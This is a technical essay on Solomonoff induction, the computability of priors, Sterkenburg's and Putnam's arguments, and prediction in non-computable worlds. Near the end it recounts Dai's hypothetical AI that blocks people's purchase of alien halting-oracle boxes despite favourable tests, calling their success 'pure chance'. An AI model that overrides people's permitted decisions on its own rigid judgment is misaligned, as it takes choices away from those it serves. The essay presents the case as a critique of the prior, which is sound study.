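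The prior excludes an exact non-computable constant if the observations depend on ever more of its digits, as with the coin that lands heads with probability Ω. The list still contains hypotheses that use the first thousand or million digits of Ω, so the agent's loss depends on how well these approximations predict. The wave that reaches the height Ω is a similar case if an instrument could measure that height to ever greater precision.

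The prior also excludes hypercomputers. If the black hole or the time machine worked, an agent watching it would be in the same position as AIXI with the box that answers halting questions.

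## Does the prior assume computable physics, or only computable reasoning?

One of the programs on the list behind Solomonoff's prior gives a 70% chance to a 1 at every step. We can read it as describing a world where the data come from a coin weighted towards 1, or as a forecaster who says "70%" every time, wherever the data come from. The mathematics is the same, but the two readings need different assumptions.

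Using the prior assumes that some program describes nature if the hypotheses are possible worlds. The hypotheses can also be read as methods of prediction, in which case nature can be anything and the prior only has to include every method that someone could carry out. A halting oracle is then a problem only if someone could predict its answers better than the agent does. Sterkenburg calls the goal under the first reading *universal reliability*, which means converging on the truth in every computable world. He calls the goal under the second *universal optimality*, which means doing about as well as every possible method.

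### Hypotheses as worlds

Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, reads the hypotheses as worlds. He supposes that the data come from a true distribution μ, and calls it an "essential" assumption that the list contains μ. For any computable μ, Solomonoff's convergence theorem then puts a limit on the errors of the prior M:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu\big[(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c$$

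Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before step t, and M(0 | x) is the probability M(x0)/M(x) that the next bit is 0. $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over the data that μ might produce, and c is a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify μ. If we ignore c, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 on average. Every forecast that is off by a tenth or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the agent makes, on average, fewer than 35,000 such forecasts in an endless run. With probability 1, its forecasts converge on the true probabilities.

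If μ is not computable, K(μ) is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply, so the worlds reading needs the physical Church-Turing thesis. Sterkenburg points out in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that even someone who accepted that nature must be computable in some sense would still have to justify choosing one level of computability over another.

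### Hypotheses as methods

The other reading came up in an online discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009). The cryptographer Wei Dai and the researcher Abram Demski wanted a prior that allows for an uncomputable universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that Solomonoff's prior does not assume a computable universe: "It's trying to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe." He argued that if people's reasoning is computable, the prior already includes it, even when they reason about things that no program can compute.

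Sterkenburg reports that the statistician Mark Schervish made a similar point in 1985, when he quipped that, as far as he knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute did not hamper nature. Solomonoff's 1964 paper also fits this reading well, since he wanted a model at least as good as any other anyone might propose.

One list can serve both readings because a forecaster and a probability distribution contain the same information. Multiplying a forecaster's successive probabilities gives a probability for the whole string. For example, a forecaster that always gives 1 a probability of 70% gives the string 110 a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. Conversely, dividing μ(x1) by μ(x) recovers the forecast probability that the bit after x is 1.

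Under the methods reading, the Bayesian mixture ξ combines the predictions of a panel of forecasters. At each step, it takes a weighted average of their forecasts, then shifts weight towards those who gave a higher probability to what happened. A branch of machine learning called *prediction with expert advice* studies such methods without assuming anything about where the data come from.

### The bound on log loss

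We can compare forecasters by their *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of one half, the loss is one bit. For a probability of one quarter it is two bits, and for a probability of one it is zero.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so a forecaster's total loss on a string x is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gives to x as a whole:

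$$L_i(x) = -\log_2 \mu_i(x)$$

On the string 110, the forecaster who always says 70% loses −log₂ 0.147, or about 2.8 bits.

The mixture's probability for x is the sum of $w_j\,\mu_j(x)$ over all the forecasters j. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

This is the property called dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and gives the bound:

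$$L_\xi(x) \;\le\; L_i(x) - \log_2 w_i$$

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of forecaster i by at most −log₂ wᵢ. The proof assumes only that x is a string of bits, so x could come from a computable process, coin tosses or an opponent with a halting oracle.

For example, a method that takes 1,000 bits to specify has a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$, so its total gain over the mixture is at most 1,000 bits. For M itself, the limit is higher by a constant that depends on the universal machine. If the method is certain and right whenever the mixture gives even odds, it gains one bit each time, and this can happen at most 1,000 times. If it gives 60% to each actual outcome while the mixture gives 50%, it gains about 0.26 bits per step and can keep this advantage for at most about 3,800 steps. Over a million steps, its average advantage is at most a thousandth of a bit per step.

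The bound applies only to log loss, not to money won or lost in bets. It also doesn't guarantee that the mixture's forecasts converge whenever some rival's do, which Sterkenburg notes would be too much to expect.

The bound alone doesn't guarantee that the mixture's forecasts settle down. Suppose that from step 2 onward, a rival gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − 1/t at step t. The rival gets ever closer to certainty, but its total loss after n steps is log₂ n bits, which grows without limit. Now suppose that the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a probability of 1 at every other step. Its total loss is never greater than the rival's, so it satisfies the bound, but its forecasts keep returning to 1/2.

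### A comparison with Reichenbach

Sterkenburg compares the methods reading with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. David Hume argued that nobody can show, without circular reasoning, that patterns in past observations will continue. Reichenbach accepted this, but argued that induction would succeed if any method could.

His own version was about frequencies. His "straight rule" uses the frequency observed so far to estimate the long-run frequency. These estimates will approach the long-run frequency if there is one, and no method can find it if there isn't. Most philosophers have not been persuaded, partly because infinitely many other rules would also approach the right frequency eventually, even though they can disagree with the straight rule for arbitrarily long.

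The argument for Solomonoff's prior has the same form as Reichenbach's argument for induction. We can't rule out an uncomputable world in which the mixture predicts badly, but every computable method would also predict badly there, because the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any given computable method by at most a constant. This bound makes the argument more precise than Reichenbach's, and it covers every computable forecasting method rather than only estimates of frequency.

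However, Reichenbach's argument was meant to justify *using* induction, and people can use the straight rule. The corresponding argument for Solomonoff's prior works only if the mixture is also a method someone could carry out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published an argument against any such method in 1963, the year before Solomonoff's paper. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a "universal learning machine", and required that the machine eventually pick up any computable pattern in its data and that it be computable itself.

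Sterkenburg describes the dispute over the first requirement. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are special. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it were true, so a formula meant to capture those methods should be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law like that.

Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, there is a program that defeats it by printing, at each step, whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability, or a 1 if the two were equally likely.

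A simple example is Laplace's rule of succession, which, after n bits containing k ones, gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. It starts at 1/2, so the program prints 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the program prints 0. After one 1 and one 0, the rule is back at 1/2, and the program prints 1 again. The output is 101010…, an obvious pattern, yet Laplace's rule never gives a probability above 1/2 to the bit that actually comes next. A better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same program would then print a different one that it fails to learn.

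A predictor loses at least one bit at every step on its own defeating sequence, while a rival that runs the defeating program loses nothing. The gap grows past any fixed limit, so no computable predictor can satisfy the log-loss bound against every computable rival. The mixture of all computable predictors does satisfy it, so the mixture can't be computable.

This undermines the comparison with Reichenbach. The argument equates possible methods with computable predictors, but the mixture that nearly matches them all is not computable, so it isn't a possible method by the argument's own standard.

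Putnam thought a different approach could meet both requirements. In this approach, a scientist puts the hypotheses that people propose in order, and always predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientist will eventually settle on it.

Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that this only moves the difficulty to the supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also including programs that get stuck. A supply that contains all of them and leaves out the programs that get stuck must therefore come from something uncomputable. If Putnam's scientist may rely on such a supply, there is no reason to deny it to a Bayesian.

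### A list that contains its own best member

Levin designed his version of the theory to avoid Putnam's argument. Mathematicians had already dealt with a similar problem for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could calculate f(i, x), the value at x of the ith function on a list of all computable functions that give an answer for every input. Then f(x, x) + 1 would also be such a function, yet it would differ from every function on the list, because it would differ from the ith function at x = i.

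Letting the list include programs that never finish on some inputs avoids the contradiction. If the ith program never finishes on input i, there is no value to add 1 to. A program can list all of these partial functions, and a universal machine can compute any of them.

Levin widened the list of probability distributions in the same way, to include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. M is on this list and dominates everything on it. If each entry counts as a possible method, then M is a possible method that does nearly as well as any other, and Reichenbach's argument seems to work after all.

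Sterkenburg found a flaw in this defence. A prediction method must supply the probability that the next bit is 1, which is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Approximating M from below doesn't approximate this ratio from below, because the estimate of the denominator can rise as well as that of the numerator. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.006 for M(x1) and 0.010 for M(x), which makes the ratio 0.6. Finding more programs that output x followed by 0 might then raise the estimate of M(x) to 0.020, and the ratio would fall to 0.3.

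*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* contained the first proof that no other procedure can approximate these predictions from below either. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, based on Putnam's original argument. Suppose that some program could produce estimates of M's next-bit probabilities that only ever rise towards the true values. Once an estimate passed one half, the true probability would certainly be above one half. A second program could use this to build a troublesome sequence:

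- It considers longer and longer runs of 1s, improving its estimates as it goes. The sequence 1111… is computable and M learns every computable sequence, so the program eventually finds a run after which M gives another 1 more than one half. It prints that run, followed by a 0.
- It then considers what would happen if only 1s followed. That sequence would also be computable, so the program eventually finds another point at which M gives more than one half to a 1. It prints the 1s up to that point, followed by another 0.
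- It carries on in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn to predict it. But whenever the next bit is 0, M gives 1 a probability of more than one half, and there are infinitely many 0s. This is a contradiction, so the estimates that only rise can't exist.

M's predictions are still limit-computable, but this doesn't lead to the same contradiction. The second program could never determine when to print a 0, because an estimate above one half might later fall below it.

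If we counted every limit-computable predictor as a possible method, M would no longer be the best, because Putnam's construction also works for these predictors. With a halting oracle, one can compute each prediction of a limit-computable predictor and output the opposite, and the resulting sequence is itself limit-computable. Hutter states the corresponding theorem that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

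| What counts as a method | Does one of them dominate the rest? | Are the next-bit predictions computable in the same sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | Yes |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, M | No |
| Limit-computable measures | No | Yes |

Reichenbach's argument works only if the answer in both columns is "yes." Sterkenburg shows that moving to more powerful oracles doesn't help, because the same arguments apply at every level.

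The fact that a program can approximate M's predictions doesn't help much either. To issue a forecast, someone has to decide when to stop improving the estimate. If a program decides, the whole forecaster is computable, and some computable sequence defeats it. If no program can decide, M's predictions are not attainable in the sense that "approximate" suggests.

### What remains of the methods reading

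In his dissertation, *Universal prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg concludes that one can't interpret the Solomonoff-Levin definition as a universal prediction method. In his later chapter, he considers the suggestion that M is the best available compromise between power and computability. He replies that one could equally say it fails both of Putnam's requirements, and that no universal method exists if these really are requirements.

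Sterkenburg sees little reason to prefer M if we give up on optimality and value only reliability. M does learn every computable sequence, but a plain mixture of all the computable measures is equally reliable in computable worlds, and its probabilities, unlike M's, add up to one. Neither M nor the mixture is computable. Valuing M only for its reliability also brings back the worlds reading, with its assumption that nature is computable.

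The critique does not affect the log-loss bound. Yudkowsky claimed that no computable reasoner can beat Solomonoff's prior, M, by more than a fixed amount, and that is a theorem. But it does not follow that M is the method to use, because nobody can adopt it, though it can still serve as a standard for judging other methods.

Solomonoff's prior, M, isn't the only such standard. In the 2009 discussion, Demski pointed out that other uncomputable priors dominate it, so they satisfy the same kind of bound. Anyone able to carry out limit-computable methods exactly would have better options than M in some worlds, so M isn't special just because its predictions are limit-computable. For instance, a person with a halting oracle could work out each digit of Ω in advance and lose nothing, while M would lose about one bit per digit.

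### Is human reasoning computable?

The methods reading still needs the assumption that human reasoning is computable. The original Church-Turing thesis supports this for anything a person does by following explicit rules, but people also guess and have hunches they can't explain. The brain is a physical system, and if physics is not computable, the brain might make use of that, as Penrose believes it does. One of the main reasons for thinking that a brain's behaviour is computable is that physics seems to be, so the methods reading may still rely on the physical thesis it was supposed to make unnecessary.

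In his reply to Yudkowsky, Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat Solomonoff's prior at prediction, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics would not seem to help. But he asked what would happen if the human used uncomputable physics to "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". Such a person could have an uncomputable prior, which might do better than Solomonoff's.

The natural reply is to treat the uncomputable part of a person's thinking as part of the environment. Suppose someone has an uncomputable hunch before each event and always predicts that the hunch will come true. If the agent can see the hunches too, its hypotheses can take them as inputs, just as AIXI's hypotheses take actions. The rule "predict whatever the hunch was" is a short program on the agent's list. By dominance, the agent's total loss on the events exceeds the rule's by at most a fixed amount, even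 though the hunches are uncomputable.

This reply works if the agent has access to the hunches. If it doesn't, the person has information that the agent lacks, and the bound doesn't limit how far ahead the person can get. The methods reading therefore doesn't require physics to be computable, but it does require the agent to have access to any uncomputable resource that its rivals use. Dai suggested that a Bayesian agent might build a hypercomputer, and that the two together might behave like an agent with an uncomputable prior, but he left the question open.

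Dai also pointed out that someone can reason computably about probabilities that no program can calculate. A person might believe that the chance of a 0 at step n is 1/BB(n). No program can calculate this chance for every n, but one can prove things about it, such as that it shrinks towards zero as n grows. (Dai's own example was the single number 1/BB(100), but for any single fraction there is a program that prints it, so the chance has to vary from step to step.) The log-loss bound still holds, because a computable person who has to state a forecast can state only a number that some computation produced. Dai claimed that such beliefs could nevertheless lead to better decisions.

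## How well does the agent predict in a non-computable world?

The log-loss bound limits how much better any computable predictor can do than the agent, but the agent and all computable predictors might predict badly. How well the agent predicts depends on what is non-computable about its data.

### Coin flips

An endless sequence of fair coin flips is almost surely non-computable, but the odds are computable, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies. If it takes 10 bits to specify a fair coin, the agent's squared errors add up to at most about 3.5 on average (ignoring the constant that depends on the universal machine). Its forecasts converge to 50% with probability 1.

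A result that holds with probability 1 can still have exceptions. Mathematicians call a sequence *Martin-Löf random* if it passes every test for randomness that a program can carry out, in a sense that Per Martin-Löf made precise. Almost all sequences of coin flips are Martin-Löf random, but the agent's forecasts can fail to converge on 50% for some of these random sequences. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, recounts how he found a gap in the published proof that the forecasts always converge on them. He and Andrej Muchnik then showed that the proof cannot be repaired. The exceptional sequences have probability zero, so they make no difference to someone tossing a real coin, but they matter for claims about one particular sequence, such as the digits of Ω.

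### A coin with a non-computable bias

The convergence theorem doesn't cover the coin that lands heads with probability Ω. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction may converge on some incomputable distributions, and gives an example that uses an incomputable real number.

Laplace's rule of succession, which is computable, shows why the agent does well with a biased coin. Write 1 for heads and take any string of n tosses with k heads. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such strings. A coin with a fixed bias gives them all the same probability, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most $1/\binom{n}{k}$. Laplace's rule gives each of them exactly

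$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

After n tosses, the total log loss of Laplace's rule therefore exceeds that of someone who knows the coin's exact bias by at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits for a million tosses. The agent's prior dominates Laplace's rule, so the agent's loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant.

A million tosses reveal a coin's bias only to within about one part in a thousand, or roughly ten binary digits. The agent loses almost nothing by not knowing the later digits of Ω, because they have hardly affected the data yet. The quantity that doubles every second and drops its whole-number part is much harder to predict, because each step reveals another binary digit of its starting value.

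### An orb that emits the digits of Ω

Suppose an orb in the solar system emits the binary digits of Ω one after another. An observer who guesses this can check the first few digits by proving which short programs halt. But Chaitin proved that any fixed set of true axioms can settle only finitely many digits of Ω, so the observer eventually has no better forecast than 50% for each new digit.

The agent does about as well. By dominance, its total loss after n digits is at most n bits plus a constant. The loss can't be much less than n bits either, because the digits of Ω are incompressible: any program that prints the first n of them must be at least n bits long, minus a constant. (These limits apply only to the total. Ω is one particular Martin-Löf random sequence, so the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the individual forecasts settle on exactly 50%.)

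The agent's total loss over n steps can't exceed n bits plus a constant, even against an opponent who somehow knew its forecasts. As in Putnam's argument, such an opponent could always supply the less likely bit, so the agent's loss would be at least one bit at every step. Because the total is bounded, the losses in excess of one bit per step must have a finite sum, which forces the agent's forecasts towards 50%.

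Now suppose a second orb repeats each digit just after the first orb emits it. A short program expresses the hypothesis that the first orb's digits are coin flips and the second orb copies them. Each match doubles the odds of this hypothesis against the hypothesis that both orbs' digits are independent coin flips. The agent soon predicts the second orb's digits with near certainty, although it still can't predict the first orb's.

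### A sheet of paper with a thousand digits

Suppose instead that aliens sell us a sheet of paper listing what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of Ω. Mathematicians quickly verify a few of them, and later generations verify a few more. As the matches accumulate, people become more confident that the remaining digits are correct.

One might argue that the agent can't become more confident in this way. No program can find a pattern in the digits of Ω, so the agent should give each newly checked digit a 50% chance of matching the sheet, however many have matched before.

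This argument overlooks the fact that the sheet is part of the agent's data. The digits of Ω are unpredictable to someone who hasn't seen them, but anyone who has the sheet can predict the results of the checks by reading them off. The program that does so is short because it doesn't have to contain the thousand digits. Suppose this copying hypothesis takes 100 bits more to specify than the hypothesis that the checks are coin flips. It then starts with odds of 1 to $2^{100}$, and each match doubles them. If we consider only these two hypotheses, the agent's forecasts are as follows:

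| Matches so far | Odds of copying against coin flips | Probability that the next digit matches |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 50.05% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 110 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.95% |

The agent stays near 50% for the first 90 or so checks, then changes its forecasts within about 20 more. Over all thousand checks, it loses about 100 bits more than someone who trusted the sheet from the start.

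The agent's confidence doesn't grow entirely smoothly after that. Hutter points out that M gives a wrong bit at step t a probability of at least about $2^{-K(t)}$, so its predictions are worse at steps whose numbers have short descriptions. For example, it takes few extra bits to specify that the sheet is reliable only up to digit 512, so the agent is more cautious about the next digit than about most others nearby.

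These forecasts cover only the results of checks. Someone who believes the sheet contains the digits of Ω also has a belief about the digits nobody will ever check, while the copying program only repeats what is on the sheet.

### When the constant exceeds the evidence

The agent's success with the sheet depends on the assumption that the copying hypothesis takes 100 bits more to specify than the coin hypothesis. If it took 1,500 bits more, a thousand matches would still leave odds of $2^{500}$ to 1 against it. The agent would assign a probability of about 50% to every digit on the sheet, for a total log loss of about 1,000 bits. This wouldn't violate the log-loss bound, which would allow the agent to lose 1,500 bits more than the copying hypothesis. A bound that loose is useless to an agent that will see fewer than 1,500 bits of evidence.

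Copying is a simple operation, so 100 bits may seem reasonable, but the actual number depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter writes that such constants "plague" most results in the field. He considers finding a class of "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine, but this doesn't help if the data run out before then.

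If the data are non-computable, the choice between versions of the Solomonoff-Levin predictor can matter even with unlimited data. Sterkenburg reports that for any two versions, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

Özkural proposes to remove the arbitrary choice of reference machine by using the universe itself. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical machine that could emit it. This would make the constants less arbitrary, but not small. He acknowledges that the universe is a computer of the lowest possible level, and that describing anything on a human scale in its terms would take so much information that an agent would also need a large stock of prior knowledge.

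Experience can make the constants small. An agent that has watched people check thousands of other claims already gives most of its weight to programs that can compare a claim with the result of a check. Applying such a program to a new sheet might take only a few more bits. People's early trust in the sheet would also come from experience, so a fair comparison would give the agent the same experience. The constants remain large for ideas unlike anything in the agent's past data.

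### Patterns in otherwise unstructured data

The calculation for the sheet considered only two hypotheses. This is safe if the original digits are coin flips, because the originals and the copies together then follow a computable distribution, which the convergence theorem covers. It's less safe if the digits are those of Ω or an opponent chooses them, because the log-loss bound then limits only the agent's total loss on originals and copies together. In principle, the agent could keep making errors on the copies and make up for them by doing better than 50% on the originals.

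In 2009 Hutter listed prediction in a non-computable world as an open problem. His example was a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but which is otherwise non-computable. He wrote that every child would soon notice the repetition, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would learn to predict the repeated bits.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that it does if one rescales the prior. The rescaled version divides the weight of each continuation by the weight of both continuations together, rather than by M(x):

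$$M_{\text{norm}}(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

In the toy example with four programs, rescaling turns the third bit's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/6 into 4/5 and 1/5.

Lattimore and colleagues prove a theorem about any program f that reads the data so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Suppose that f makes infinitely many predictions, all of them correct. Then the probability that the rescaled prior assigns to the bits f predicts converges to 1. This holds whatever the other bits are, even if they are random, non-computable or chosen by an opponent.

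The proof considers programs that print the data so far and then a wrong bit. Since f always gives an answer, one can check any program's output against f and stop the program at the first disagreement. This turns each of these programs into one that prints a single finite string and halts. Programs that halt contribute only a small share of the weight of a long string, because they have to specify where the string ends. For instance, a program that prints exactly n 1s and halts has to specify n, while one short program that prints 1s forever adds its weight to every string of 1s. By a lemma that Lattimore and colleagues took from other mathematicians, this share goes to zero along every infinite sequence, and so does the probability of the wrong bit.

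Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the lemma came from a private communication and that they could find no public proof of it. They remove the doubt about convergence by proving it in a different way.

### What goes wrong without rescaling

Lattimore and colleagues also proved that there is a sequence in which every bit appears twice, yet the original M's probability for the second copy doesn't converge to 1. This happens because M assigns some probability to the data ending.

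The procedure for building the sequence starts with a number n and an empty string. Whenever one of the two possible next bits is found to have a weight above $2^{-n}$, the procedure adds the other bit. Each addition loses more than $2^{-n}$ of the weight, so the procedure must stop after fewer than $2^n$ additions. The two continuations then weigh at most $2^{1-n}$ together. But the string itself is easy to specify, because the procedure depends only on n. If n is 100, the string weighs at least about $2^{-13}$ and its continuations together at most $2^{-99}$, ignoring constants. M then assigns a probability close to 1 to the data having ended. Joining such strings for larger and larger n and doubling every bit gives a sequence in which this keeps happening.

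The failure does little harm in practice, because M's probability for the correct copy stays above some fixed positive number while its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero. Choosing the more probable bit will therefore give the right prediction every time from some point on. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define M slightly differently, think the failure occurs for some universal priors but not all.

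### How quickly the agent learns a pattern

Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the agent learns. For a fully computable sequence, the agent's errors (the probabilities it gives to wrong bits) have a finite sum, roughly proportional to the length of the program that prints the sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that no similar bound holds for the bits that f names, though Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that one might. Even for a pattern as simple as repeated bits, the sum can grow without limit if the other bits are sufficiently unfavourable. The growth in the proof is very slow, about log n/(log log n)² after n bits. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring a constant factor, that is about 1 after a million bits and about 10 after $2^{1024}$ bits.

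They also proved that the *squares* of the errors have a finite sum. Both results can hold because errors can shrink like 1/n. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but the sum of the squares, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, does not.

However, their upper limit on the sum of squares grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For a pattern of 100 bits it is about $10^{68}$, ignoring a constant factor, and they don't know whether the true limit is much lower. Their result is better for rules that sort items into two classes within a fixed time, where the figure for the same length is about two billion. One of their examples is a rule that tells black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule should be fairly simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex, so the ordinary convergence theorem gives only a weak guarantee. The problem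 of learning a simple pattern in complicated data therefore arises in computable worlds too.

These figures are worst-case guarantees. If the rest of the data behave like coin flips, the agent can learn a 100-bit pattern from little more than 100 examples, as it did with the sheet.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also describe a variant with a stronger guarantee. Its hypotheses receive the unpredictable data as inputs and predict only the remaining bits. The sum of the errors then has a finite limit. By the dominance argument, this limit is about 69 for a 100-bit pattern, ignoring the machine-dependent constant.

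### Using one non-computable signal to predict another

A stream of digits of Ω would help the agent predict only other things that are non-computable. It would not help predict the output of an ordinary computer, because the programs behind the prior have unlimited time and can already work out the result of any finite computation.

Suppose a second orb goes through a list of programs and reports whether each one ever halts. Once the first orb has emitted n digits of Ω, a short rule can use them, by the method described earlier, to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. If the digits were wrong, the rule might run forever, because the running total might never reach the number they give. The basic theorem doesn't cover such a rule, because it requires f to give an answer for every possible string of data. Lattimore and colleagues proved an extension that requires f to answer only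 for the data that actually occur. Since the first orb's digits are correct, the rule always finishes, and the rescaled prior's forecasts for the second orb converge on the right answers.

The extension still requires the rule to be right every time. If a random tenth of the second orb's reports were wrong, neither version of the theorem would apply. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the agent can learn random patterns of this kind in arbitrary data.

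They also suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever. An agent that could see only the second orb might try running each program and predicting "halts" if it stops. This rule would never return an answer for a program that doesn't halt. The agent would still learn to predict the reports on programs that halt within any given computable time limit, but no computable limit covers all the programs that halt.

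## Can the agent come to believe in a halting oracle?

Four years before his exchange with Yudkowsky, Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined an AI that refuses to believe in a halting oracle whatever it observes. In his scenario, an advanced alien civilization contacts Earth and claims that some laws of physics are not computable. The aliens say they can make black boxes that answer halting questions, one per hour. They give away a free sample and offer to sell more, but nobody may open the boxes to find out how they work.

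Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the aliens' claim. Many people are ready to spend their savings on boxes for their families. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its designers gave it a form of Solomonoff's prior, so it says there is "zero probability" that halting oracles can exist and that the sample's correct answers must be "pure chance".

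Dai concluded that Solomonoff's prior doesn't fully capture what people mean by induction, because people would not go on rejecting uncomputable phenomena whatever the evidence. (He added that priors based on more powerful machines have the same defect.)

### Would the agent put the answers down to chance?

The AI reports its prior correctly when it gives the oracle zero probability, but luck isn't the only other explanation for the box's record. The box could be something computable that has answered every question correctly so far, such as a program that contains the list of answers. A program listing a million answers would need about a million bits, so the AI would find it no more likely than a million lucky guesses, but a much shorter program can produce the same answers.

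Suppose the scientists ask which of eight programs halt, and someone tells them that exactly three do. They can run all eight side by side until three have stopped. They then know that the other five will run forever, so the count is enough for them to work out all eight answers.

The same method works for the first million programs in any fixed order. Between 0 and 1,000,000 of them halt, so the number that halt takes only about 20 bits to write down. This is the easy half of a lemma that the computer scientist Janis Barzdins proved in 1968. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1995) states it this way: a program that is told n needs at most about log₂ n bits, plus a constant, to print the first n answers. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* gives a bound of about 2 log₂ n bits for a program that isn't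 told n, which is about 40 bits for a million answers.

Suppose the instructions for running the programs and counting those that halt take another 100 bits. The agent's total log loss on the million answers is then at most about 140 bits, ignoring the small number of bits needed to separate the parts of the program. If the box were guessing, each answer would add one bit of loss, for a total of a million. The agent therefore ends up practically certain that the box is not guessing. It should still suspect a fraud in which the box is a computer whose makers supplied it with the number of programs that halt.

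This conclusion would not take long to reach. At one question per hour, the scientists would have nearly 8,800 answers after the first year, though a million would take 114 years. The agent's total loss on those first 8,800 would be at most about 130 bits, so it would have given a probability of one half or less to at most about 130 of the correct answers.

These figures assume that the scientists ask their questions in an order that a short program can reproduce. If they make up the questions as they go along, a program can't work through the later ones in advance. But if they ask only about programs of up to 10,000 bits, the number of those programs that halt is enough to answer every question, and it takes about 10,000 bits to write down, which is still only 1% of a million.

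### Right next time, but not forever

The box is much easier to predict than the orb that emits the digits of Ω, although both eventually give the same information. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains that the first n halting answers contain at most about log₂ n bits of information, whereas Ω packs the same information as densely as possible. The limit on the agent's total loss on the box's answers rises by only about two bits each time the number of answers doubles, and is about 160 bits for a billion answers.

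But the loss never stops growing, because no program prints the complete sequence of halting answers. After a million correct answers, the agent may be nearly certain that the next one will be correct, and the one after that. But it still assigns zero probability to the box being right forever, so it is sure that the box will eventually make a mistake or stop answering.

These beliefs are consistent because the agent's hypotheses include programs that answer correctly up to question 2,000,000, others up to question 3,000,000, and so on without end. Each program eventually fails, but at any given time most of the weight can belong to programs that will not fail for a long while.

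### An agent with limited computing power

The short program that reconstructs the answers can be extremely slow, because it has to wait for the last of the halting programs to stop, and no computable function bounds how long this will take. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so the delay doesn't affect the ideal agent. But a real AI can use only hypotheses that produce their predictions in time.

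The hard half of Barzdins' lemma shows how much a time limit matters. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states it for sets of whole numbers whose members a program can list one by one. For some of these sets, under any computable time limit, a program that prints which of the first n numbers are members must be at least a fixed fraction of n bits long. Membership questions are halting questions, because one can ask the box whether a search through the list for a given number ever ends. The fraction depends on the time limit and may be small. If it were one hundredth, a program giving a million answers would need at least 10,000 bits, compared with about 40 without a time limit.

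The same limit applies to forecasts. A forecaster can compress data by giving short codes to outcomes to which it assigns high probability. If its total log loss is L bits, the compressed record is about L bits long. So every computable forecaster's total loss on these questions grows in proportion to the number of answers.

To a limited AI, some of the box's answers will therefore look like coin flips, but that is no reason to attribute the box's success to chance. A limited AI can apply the hypothesis that later checks will agree with the box in almost no time. It can therefore come to trust the box, as the ideal agent came to trust the sheet of digits, but only if someone can check the answers.

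### What tests could show

"Halts" is the easier answer to check, because the testers can run the program until it stops. A modern computer can do this in a moment for any five-state machine that halts, but some six-state machines that halt run for more steps than any physical computer could execute.

If the box answers "never halts", testers can't confirm the answer by running the program, though they can refute it if the program stops. They need a mathematical proof to confirm it, and no sound system of axioms that a program can list provides such a proof for every program that runs forever. If one did, a programmer could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching for a proof that it never stops.

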